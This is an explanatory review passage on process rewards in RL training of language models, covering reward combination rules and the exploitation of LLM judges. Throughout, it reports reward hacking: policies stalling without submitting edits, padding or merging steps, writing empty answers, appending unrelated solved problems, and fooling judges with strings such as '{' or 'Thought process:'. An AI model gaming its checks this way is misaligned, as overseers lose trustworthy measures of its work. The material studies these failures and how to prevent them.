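A finished edit received an outcome score between 0 and 1. For the first two types, a rule compared the edit with the released trailer. Rough Cut combined a rule with the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Fine Cut relied on the judge alone. Process scores came from a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated each turn +1, 0 or −1 and voted three times. The training code compared a turn's score with the scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the task, which gave a process advantage, and added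 this to the usual GRPO advantage:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+w\,A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

In one run, the weight $w$ stayed at 0.5. In another, it was 0.5 for the first 20 updates and then followed the schedule

$$w(u)=0.5\left(1-\frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

until it reached zero at update 30. The weight falls quickly at first. It is 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. The last 20 updates used only the outcome reward.

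| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Decayed process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 |
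| Self-distillation, turn suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

The outcome reward alone did well on the three shorter types of task. Adding process scores with a fixed weight made the policy worse on all three, and on Content Selection it scored barely above the 0.478 that comes from selecting every shot. On Fine Cut, process scores helped even with a fixed weight, and helped more when the weight decayed.

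### How the process reward rose while the work went unfinished

With a fixed weight, the process reward rose throughout training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The policy had learned to keep gathering evidence until it ran out of turns or text, often without submitting an edit, and a missing edit scores zero.

| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Images viewed | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
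| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Decayed process weight | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the process scores first encouraged useful habits, such as looking at the footage, and that the policy later overdid them. This is plausible given the scoring rules, under which a turn earns +1 for uncovering relevant new information, 0 for routine file operations, and no credit just for producing a valid answer file. An attempt that inspects another clip can therefore score higher at a given turn than one that submits its answer, so scores that may each be reasonable for their turn together reward the policy for never finishing.

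Decaying the weight removed this incentive before it did much damage, and the policy kept some of the habits. It viewed about 50% more images than the policy trained on outcomes alone, and its reasoning was longer.

The comparison has weaknesses. Each method had only one training run. The decayed run also started from the fixed run's state at update 20, and Zhao and colleagues chose the decay period after seeing when the fixed run went wrong, which a developer couldn't do on a first attempt. The clearest gain was on Fine Cut, where one Gemini model produced the entire outcome score and another produced the process scores. If the two models share biases, some of that gain may not reflect better editing.

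### Why self-distillation failed here

The self-distillation runs used no reward, and the teacher was a frozen copy of the untrained policy. In one run, the teacher was given the reference answer. In the other, Gemini 3.8 Flash suggested the next action before each turn, and the teacher was given that suggestion.

Reference answers made little difference. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the useful part of the signal was diluted because the loss averaged over all tokens. The 5% of turns where teacher and policy disagreed most accounted for 47% of the disagreement but only 18% of the tokens. With suggestions, the average disagreement was about 15 times larger and the updates were much bigger; 22 of the 50 exceeded the size limit. The policy's attempts shrank from about 42 turns to 12, and its reasoning from 644 characters per turn to 59. In over a third of attempts, it looked at no images.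 Zhao and colleagues don't claim that large updates caused the collapse.

Another possible cause is that a teacher given a suggestion for the next step has little need to reason or look for information. A policy that copies this brevity without having the suggestion has to guess, which fits the warning in *One Symptom, Three Levers* about information that the policy would have to assume.

These results are weak evidence against learning from a critic's words. Gemini wrote its suggestions before the policy acted, so they were advice rather than critiques of what the policy had done. The self-distillation runs also used one attempt per task, compared with eight in the other runs, so they had far less data.

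### Where detailed feedback had room to help

The video-editing results suggest that detailed feedback helps most on long tasks, but length alone doesn't explain the benefit, since Pu and colleagues did well with outcome rewards on repairs of up to 80 turns. The mix of good and bad turns may matter more. Zhao and colleagues had the process judge rate every turn of the untrained policy and calculated a mixing score, which is 0 if an attempt's rated turns are all good or all bad and 1 if they are evenly split. Fine Cut scored 0.65, and the other types scored between 0.30 and 0.39. Giving every turn in an attempt the same credit does little harm when most turns are good, but it does more harm when many are bad and get the same credit as the good ones.

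Larger groups might have closed the gap on Fine Cut. Zhao and colleagues used eight attempts per task, the group size at which the AppWorld policy did much worse. But the video scores were rarely all-or-nothing, so groups in which every attempt got the same score were probably less of a problem there than on AppWorld.

Detailed feedback could also help when success is very rare. To have an 80% chance of a group with both successes and failures, a policy that succeeds 5% of the time needs about 32 attempts, but one that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs about 1,600. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the policy may never produce the right answer and so never receives a signal. DeepSeek's early experiments may be an example. Its 7- and 16-billion-parameter models made no meaningful progress on AIME with outcome rewards,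 while models with 32 billion or more did. DeepSeek attributes this to the small models' limited capacity, since their longer answers became repetitive. A later run with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics succeeded.

The decay schedule worked because the process scores were most useful early in training. GRPO's hidden step rewards are sparsest at that stage, when the answers in a group share the least text. *RSPO* (2026), which covers agents that act over many turns, likewise says that training is slow with outcome rewards and faster with process rewards, but that process rewards can conflict with the outcome. *RLVP* (2026) calls most learned intermediate rewards for agents fragile under optimisation. It finds that their benefit depends on whether the policy can reach the states that earn them, and on using an algorithm that limits the size of each update.

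Results in mathematics give less support to the idea that short tasks don't need detailed feedback. P2T beat GRPO on every mathematics benchmark tested, and *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 53.3% with process and verifiable rewards together, versus 48.3% with verifiable rewards alone. In both cases the policy kept its outcome reward, so these results support adding step scores to a checkable result rather than replacing it.

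### Tasks without a checkable result

The view applies only where something can check the result easily and reliably. This includes much of mathematics and programming, but not medical advice, essays or the sound mix of a trailer. DeepSeek found that a language model could reliably compare a short answer with a known one, but that this worked less well for long or open-ended writing, which has no single correct answer.

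DeepSeek therefore made an exception to its rule against learned reward models when it extended R1-Zero's method to train a general assistant, DeepSeek-R1. It used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

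## How step scores are combined and how policies game the combination

Training maximises whatever number the code computes from the critic's step scores, so a policy can learn the wrong behaviour even when almost every score is correct. If the code adds the scores, for example, a policy can get a higher total by writing more steps. Researchers found this problem long before they used reinforcement learning on language models, and they worked out which extra rewards are safe to add.

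### Rewards that cancel along a path

In the 1990s, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist, rewarding it for riding towards a goal but not penalising it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), which cover the paper that solved this problem, reduce the case to four positions in a row that lead to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the trainer adds 3 for every forward move, a forward move gives 2, while a backward move still gives −1. Riding forwards and back again therefore gives a net reward of 1, and a cyclist that keeps doing this indefinitely can collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

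The paper, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the change in potential:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

If later rewards count in full, the discount factor γ is 1. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a move forwards still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3. The two cancel, so riding forwards and back loses 2 overall, as it did before the trainer added any bonus.

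For a language model, let $s_0$ be the question alone and $s_k$ the question plus the first $k$ of the answer's $n$ steps. With γ = 1, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[\Phi(s_k)-\Phi(s_{k-1})\big]=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If all finished answers have a potential of 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This is the same for every answer to the question, so it can't change which answer scores best. Suppose a critic rates the question at 0.5, the text after step 1 at 0.7 and the text after step 2 at 0.2, and step 3 finishes the answer. The extra rewards are +0.2, −0.5 and −0.2. Step 2 stands out as the mistake, and the total is −0.5 whatever the policy writes. As with the toxicity rewards of Wu and colleagues, a padding step that leaves the rating unchanged earns nothing.

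The proof compares the actions available in one state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible. The extra rewards change this total to $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Every action in that state loses the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also show that no other form of extra reward gives this guarantee unless the trainer knows more about the task.

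*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, as long as it is zero wherever an attempt can end. This condition is easy to break when a critic supplies the potential. If $\Phi(s_n)$ is the critic's rating of the finished answer, that rating stays in the total as a second outcome reward, and the policy can exploit the critic's errors.

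A potential can still speed up or slow down learning. It lowers the reward still to come from each state by $\Phi(s)$, as a baseline would, so it can make the updates more or less noisy depending on how well it is chosen. According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the reward that the best policy would still collect from that state, which is close to what a value function is meant to predict.

The guarantee is only approximate with GRPO. *TACO* (2026) rewards an agent for using a tool if the tool turns a wrong provisional answer into a right one. This reward is a change in potential, but the method applies it to whole attempts and normalises it within the group. The paper therefore uses the theorem to justify the form of the reward and does not claim that the guarantee holds for the full algorithm.

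### Why ordinary step scores do not cancel

Most process reward models judge whether each step is correct and don't subtract earlier scores, so the total grows with every correct step, as it does in RELC. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer attempts, and that even a one-off bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempt scores best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that without the potential form, the critic's errors can also change which policy is best. It recommends that developers either use potentials or justify not using them.

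In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct using PPO, with a reward for the right answer plus the sum of a process reward model's scores for each step. Accuracy on the MATH competition problems was 24.9% before training, 30.6% after training with only the right-answer reward, and 11.2% after one epoch with the step scores added. In one answer, the policy wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), and later an emoji (0.20) and the word "nothing" (0.13). The critic was right to score the last two low, but any positive score adds to the total, which reached 146 for this answer.

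Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r'_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\;0)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a step scored 0.9 gets 0 and the emoji gets −0.3, so adding a step can't increase the total reward. The other fix, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the last step gets 0 and the one before it keeps its full score. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The total is 0.9, which is the first step's score, and adding more steps after it wouldn't change that total.

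Delta resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because the policy writes the first step and can try to raise that step's score. The possible gain is small, since the step rewards add up to at most 1, while a right answer earned 5 in these experiments. Using both repairs prevented the damage, but accuracy reached 31.4%, less than a point above rewarding right answers alone. Two common ways of discouraging length, a fixed penalty per step and dividing by the answer's length, still gave some padded answers higher rewards than correct ones.

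### Scoring an answer by its worst step

PURE, the method in *Stop Summation*, replaces the sum with a minimum. Cheng and colleagues took the idea from how people use process reward models to choose among finished answers, often scoring each answer by its worst step. Their critic is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human judgements of solution steps. It gives each step a number and writes no critique.

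Let $r_t$ be the score of step $t$ and let $w$ be the worst step. The return of step $t$, the quantity from which the algorithm computes its advantage, is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

All steps up to the worst one therefore get the worst score, and later steps get nothing. The following wrong answer has two steps that plan a solution and two that carry it out badly.

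| | Step 1 (plan) | Step 2 (plan) | Step 3 (calculation) | Step 4 (calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Return with sums | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Return with the minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Even if the critic is right about all four steps, summing their scores makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, before any baseline is subtracted. The policy therefore learns to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum score makes the whole wrong answer less likely, as an outcome reward would. Cheng and colleagues show the same effect in a nine-step answer from their training data. With sums, the three opening "thinking" steps had advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82. With a softened version of the minimum, every step had a negative advantage, and the first incorrect step had the lowest, −0.32.

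Taking the minimum also removes the reward for padding, since adding a step can never raise it. If a correct answer's steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each has a return of 0.7. A fourth step scored 0.95 would have a return of 0 and leave the other returns unchanged.

The training code approximates the minimum by reweighting the scores:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\,r_i$$

The return at each step is then the sum of the reweighted scores from that step to the end. The lower the temperature $T$, the more weight goes to the worst step. At $T = 0.1$, the setting used in the main experiments, the returns in the table would be −0.49, −0.49, −0.49 and −0.48.

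### How well the minimum worked

When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. When they used the minimum step score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and average accuracy reached 49.3% without any answer key, slightly above the 48.3% from verifiable rewards alone. On MATH-500, one of the five tests, training with the minimum matched the accuracy of training with verifiable rewards in about 30% of the steps.

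A rule that depends on one score is sensitive to errors in that score. Suppose the steps of a correct answer score 0.9, 0.9, −0.5 and 0.9, and the −0.5 is a mistake by the critic. If each step's return is the minimum of its own score and all later ones, the first three steps get −0.5. If the return is the sum of those scores, all four steps get a positive return. *VeriGate* makes this objection to reducing an answer to its lowest step score or to the product of its scores. Its method sums future scores, but only when every answer in a group fails the verifiable reward. With an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy, every answer failed for 45.6% of MATH questions.

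*VeriGate* subtracts the average of these sums over all the steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation, so a habit that raises every sum equally has no effect. Padding an answer with extra steps can still increase its reward. If every step of two failed answers scores 0.5, the sums average 1.25 per step in a four-step answer and 2.25 in an eight-step answer, so the longer answer is rewarded more. The method uses the critic only on groups in which every answer fails, which limits this incentive but doesn't remove it.

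### How policies gamed PURE

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking, each with a different cause:

- **Thinking without solving.** With summed scores, the policy learned to write plans and leave out the calculation. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it listed seven headings, such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", and never calculated anything. Using the minimum prevents this.
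- **Putting everything in one step.** This came from the baseline. An early version subtracted the average reward per step of the other answers from every step. If that average is 0.1, a two-step answer loses 0.2 and a ten-step answer loses 1.0. The critic recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. A baseline computed per token removed the incentive.
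- **Not answering at all.** The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The critic reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing what follows, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if the answer then ends. The minimum offers no protection, because an answer with no real steps has no bad step.

The last of these was the most common when the critic supplied the only reward. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it began at step 270, when the critic's reward rose and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw it in every run without an answer key and consider it unavoidable with this type of critic. They suggest that a critic that writes out its assessments might avoid it.

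### Adding a few checked answers

To fix this, they gave the training code the correct answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems, chosen at random. A correct final answer to one of these problems earned an extra reward of 1, while the critic still provided the only reward on the other 7,200. The policy's input doesn't show which problems have an answer key, so a habit such as writing "Thank you" loses reward on a tenth of the problems and becomes less likely on all of them.

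This mixture stayed stable and produced the 53.3% average mentioned earlier, the best of the three. Nearly all of its five-point lead over verifiable rewards comes from one test, the 40-problem AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. On the other four tests, all three methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. With two other policies, the mixture led verifiable rewards by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and those leads did not depend on AMC23. The evidence that a few checked answers prevent hacking is therefore stronger than the evidence that they produce a much better policy than a full answer key.

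Checking final answers doesn't prevent every failure. In one run with the mixture, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. At training step 361, the policy began to produce some very long, repetitive responses that passed the answer check because their final results were correct. Training collapsed by step 365. The researchers then gave such responses no reward, but the policy switched to repeating itself in slightly different words, which their repetition detector missed.

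### Four ways to use the same critic

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared ways of combining step scores to choose among finished answers. The mean and the minimum both worked well, with the mean slightly ahead. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a critic's step judgements in four reward formulas and found that the mean did much worse in training, where the policy can adapt to how the scores are combined.

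The researchers trained their critics without human labels or an answer key. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a larger one, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times, marking each step as correct or incorrect. The majority mark became the label for each step. For each solution, the code then picked one written check that agreed with the majority on every step, and a 14-billion-parameter critic learned to reproduce it. On 788 steps that the researchers marked themselves, the majority vote matched their marks 89% of the time, and a single check matched them 76% of the time.

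Critics trained on majority-vote labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, while critics trained on labels from a checker that saw the correct answer scored 66.4. Seeing the answer had biased the checker, which accepted flawed steps when the final result was right and rejected sound steps when the result was wrong.

In the formulas below, $y_i$ is the critic's final verdict on answer $i$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). The critic marks $k_i$ of the answer's $n_i$ steps as correct. The factor $f_i$ is 1 if the answer follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

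**One verdict** ignores the step marks. GRPO turns the following reward into an advantage $A_i$ in the usual way:

$$R_i=f_i\,y_i$$

**Step averaging** adds the share of correct steps to the reward, which GRPO then normalises in the same way:

$$R_i=f_i\left(0.4\,\frac{k_i}{n_i}+0.6\,y_i\right)$$

**Selective advantage** starts from the one-verdict advantage $A_i$ and removes it wherever it disagrees with the mark of the step that contains token $t$:

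$$A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}A_i & \text{if } A_i\ge 0 \text{ and the step is correct}\\ A_i & \text{if } A_i<0 \text{ and the step is incorrect}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

**Global step reward** gives each step a reward of $c_{i,l}/n_i$, where $c_{i,l}$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. It normalises these rewards over all the steps of all the answers in the group, using their mean μ and standard deviation σ. A token in step $j$ gets

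$$A_{i,t}=0.8\,A_i+0.2\sum_{l=j}^{n_i}\frac{c_{i,l}/n_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a group contains only answers 1 and 2 to 17 × 24. Answer 1 has three correct steps, while answer 2 has two correct multiplications and a wrong addition. The table gives each step's advantage and the average accuracy Rahman and colleagues measured on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Formula | Answer 1, steps 1 to 3 | Answer 2, steps 1 to 3 | Measured accuracy |
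|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1 | 41.13% |
| Step averaging | +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1 | worst of the four |
| Selective advantage | +1, +1, +1 | 0, 0, −1 | 44.0% |
| Global step reward | +1.07, +0.98, +0.89 | −1.07, −1.16, −1.25 | 41.19% |
| Verifiable reward | +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1 | 38% |

Only selective advantage avoids penalizing the two correct multiplications. In this example, global step reward barely changes the advantages computed from a single verdict, which may be why those two methods scored almost the same. Selective advantage's lead is not large, since each AIME has 30 problems and solving one more raises the three-test average by about 1.1 points.

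### Critics that explain their marks

The critic in these comparisons explained its judgement of each step before marking it. Rahman and colleagues also trained a critic that gave the marks and a verdict without explanations, and another that gave only a verdict. With the one-verdict formula, policies scored 41.13% when trained with the critic that gave explanations, 34.0% with the one that gave marks and a verdict, and 33.53% with the one that gave only a verdict.

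The critic that gave marks without explanations scored higher on ProcessBench than the one that gave explanations (67.5 compared with 65.7), but it trained a worse policy. Rahman and colleagues attribute the better policy to the richer feedback in the explanations. But with the one-verdict formula, neither the explanations nor the marks reach the policy, so they can help only by making the verdicts more reliable on the answers the policy writes during training. The gap between the two policies was also smaller in a broader test on six benchmarks, where they scored 47.4% with explanations and 44.1% with marks alone, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained with a verifiable reward.

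The majority votes that helped to train the critic did not work as a direct reward. Rahman and colleagues rewarded the policy for agreeing with the most common result among its 16 answers. This worked about as well as the verifiable reward for about 150 steps, until the policy learned to give the same wrong result every time.

### Appending, splitting and merging

The one-verdict formula gives no reward for individual steps, but the policy still exploited it when answers had no required format. It attempted the problem, then added an unrelated one that it could already solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 to a question about a morning walk, where the correct answer was 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½. The critic judged the multiplication and gave full reward. With both critics that marked individual steps, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while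 accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

The factor $f_i$ blocks this trick. It is 1 only if the answer has a single answer section, a single boxed result and nothing after them. Code can check this because mathematical answers have a fixed form. Such a rule would be harder to write for essays or advice, and it doesn't make the critic itself any harder to distract.

With step averaging, the policy split its work into smaller steps. An answer with one wrong step out of four earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30 for its steps. If the policy splits the three correct steps into nine and leaves the wrong one unchanged, one step in ten is wrong and the answer earns 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36. This step inflation can happen even when the critic judges every step correctly.

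GRPO amplifies this small difference. If these were the only two answers in a group and both had failed, their advantages would be −1 and +1, so a gain of 0.06 from splitting would determine the whole update. Step averaging is attractive partly because it lets the policy learn when every answer in a group fails, but the policy can also gain most from splitting in those groups. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 but used 39 steps on the same problem at training step 270. Nine of those steps restated the problem and rewrote two numbers, which had previously taken two steps.

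Selective advantage also led to longer answers, even though its formula does not count steps. Rahman and colleagues found that the critic missed more errors as the answers grew. An undetected error keeps its positive advantage in a successful answer and gets zero instead of a penalty in a failed one, so the policy loses less by making errors when the critic misses more of them.

Global step reward had the opposite effect, and the policy merged its whole solution into one step. A correct one-step answer gets a step reward of 1/1 = 1, while each step of a correct ten-step answer gets 1/10 = 0.1. If the group contains only these two answers, the mean over all 11 steps is 0.18, so every step of the longer answer is below average. After normalisation and summing, the single step gets +3.16 and the opening step of the longer answer gets −3.16. The verdicts contribute nothing because they are equal,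 so the update favours merging even though the critic made no mistake.

The remedy for both splitting and merging is a penalty based on the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues report runaway growth with selective advantage only when there was no such penalty, so its score of 44.0% probably depended on the penalty as well as the formula. The penalty does not determine how many steps a problem needs. If it is too weak, the policy can still gain from splitting or merging, and if it is too strong, it penalizes solutions that really do need many or few steps. A more basic difficulty, which Rahman and colleagues also point out, is that GRPO has to compare steps from different answers even though they are not directly comparable, since one answer may do in a single step what another does in five.

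### Rewards that do not count steps

Another option is to check only whether an answer contains an error, without counting steps. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 to a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 to a right answer with a flawed step, and −1 to a wrong answer. A rule checks the final result, and a 4-billion-parameter critic looks for flawed steps. Splitting or merging the sound steps does not change the reward.

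The comparison within each group also changes the effect of the penalty as the policy improves. In a group of eight with one sound answer, one flawed answer and six wrong ones, the average reward is −0.625. The flawed answer is above average, so the update makes it more likely. When six answers are sound, one is flawed and one is wrong, the average is +0.625, and the update makes the flawed answer less likely. The process judgement therefore matters more as training goes on, without a schedule, whereas the video-editing experiment used a decaying process weight.

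A policy might still earn full reward by skipping the steps it is unsure of, because a missing step contains no error for the critic to find. Ding and colleagues list such jumps in reasoning among the flaws they want to penalise, but the penalty works only if the critic detects the jump.

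## Which of a critic's errors a policy learns to exploit

A rule for combining step scores can reward the wrong behaviour even when every score is right. Critics also misjudge some answers, and a policy can learn to write those answers. A critic's average accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicts whether this will happen.

Suppose a critic accepts any answer that consists only of the word "Solution", and one answer in 10,000 has this form. The flaw lowers the critic's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. Training makes the policy more likely to produce answers the critic accepts. If the policy ends up writing "Solution" every time, the critic wrongly accepts every answer.

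A critic that rejects correct answers at random slows learning but does not teach the policy a bad habit. If the critic accepts wrong answers that share a recognisable feature, however, the policy can learn to produce that feature. The risk of exploitation therefore depends on the critic's false-positive rate for each kind of wrong answer and on how often the policy already writes that kind of answer.

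### What static probes find

A static probe measures a critic's false-positive rate without any training, by giving the critic a fixed set of worthless answers and counting how many it accepts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such answers, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:". The judges had a reference answer to compare against, which should have made the task easy. Yet on questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as correct 67.0% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 28.9% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 were much harder to fool, at 3.4% and 0.5%.

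The researchers found this flaw by accident when a training run with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge collapsed and the policy's answers shrank to openers of fewer than 30 tokens.

To repair the flaw, they took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary graded answers. On normal answers, it agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts as well as an earlier judge of the same size trained only on the ordinary answers. On a set of open-ended questions, the earlier judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 10.9% of the time, and the repaired judge did so 2.0% of the time.

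Newer judges can have the same weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" as the right answer to 84.7% of 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year, accepted each of the test strings on at most 1.5% of the problems.

### Exposure

A policy can earn a reward only for something it writes, so a probe of the critic alone can't show which flaw the policy will find. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

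$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step, $N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of answers in the step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, 2% of them follow the pattern, and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is about 3.1. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of only about 1.2 if it appears in 0.5% of answers, because the judge's flaw is worse but the policy writes the pattern less often.

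Lyu and colleagues tested whether the pattern with the highest exposure is the first that a policy exploits. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the only reward came from a judge that had the reference answer. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as stray symbols, random characters, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and fake system messages. They used a rule that the policy never saw to check which answers were correct.

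The untrained policy almost never wrote any of these patterns, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared once at each level. A pattern's frequency therefore didn't depend on how highly the judges rated it. The researchers then measured the frequencies from 4,000 answers for each starting policy and set of problems, about 5% as many as a training run produces. They recorded all the exposure scores before reinforcement learning began.

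The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test answers that followed it, were wrong, and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The first exploited pattern had the highest exposure (false-positive rate times frequency) in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six, and the highest frequency in two. In five runs, it had the highest exposure without having the highest false-positive rate or frequency.

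False-positive rates alone were still quite informative about which patterns a policy would exploit. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, Lyu and colleagues calculated the chance that an exploited pattern would score higher than an unexploited one on each measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That chance was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for frequency. A probe can thus identify many of the dangerous flaws, but exposure is better at picking out the one the policy will use first.

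The judge's overall accuracy scored only 0.379 on this measure, so policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges more. For example, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which its developers fine-tuned from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to check answers, had an accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 0.933 for the original model. But it accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

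### A test with fewer planted exploits

In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would include by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments, each with only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more frequent but the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

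| Judge | Pattern | Frequency | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim to have used "advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
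| | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. A prediction based only on the false-positive rate would have been wrong for the first two pairs, and one based only on frequency would have been wrong for the third.

Exposure also gave a rough date. In the main runs, exploitation began at about step

$$t\approx\frac{281}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}}$$

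so an exposure of 3.1 points to a start near step 88. The relationship is close to a simple inverse, as one would expect if a policy needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded examples before a habit takes hold. The patterns exploited first had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then. In the runs with two patterns, exploitation began earlier than the formula predicts, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, though still within the range that the researchers had recorded in advance.

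### After the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it doesn't predict what happens later in training. In the run with Qwen2.5-7B in the table, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by step 300. This happened because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Once most answers in a group are "{", which the judge accepts about 69% of the time, the average reward is close to 0.69. A pattern that the judge accepts 86% of the time is then above average, and the updates make it more likely. A pattern with a high false-positive rate can take over later if the policy still writes it. The false claim about theorems had a false-positive rate of 90%, but in the first run in the table the policy stopped writing it before it could take over.

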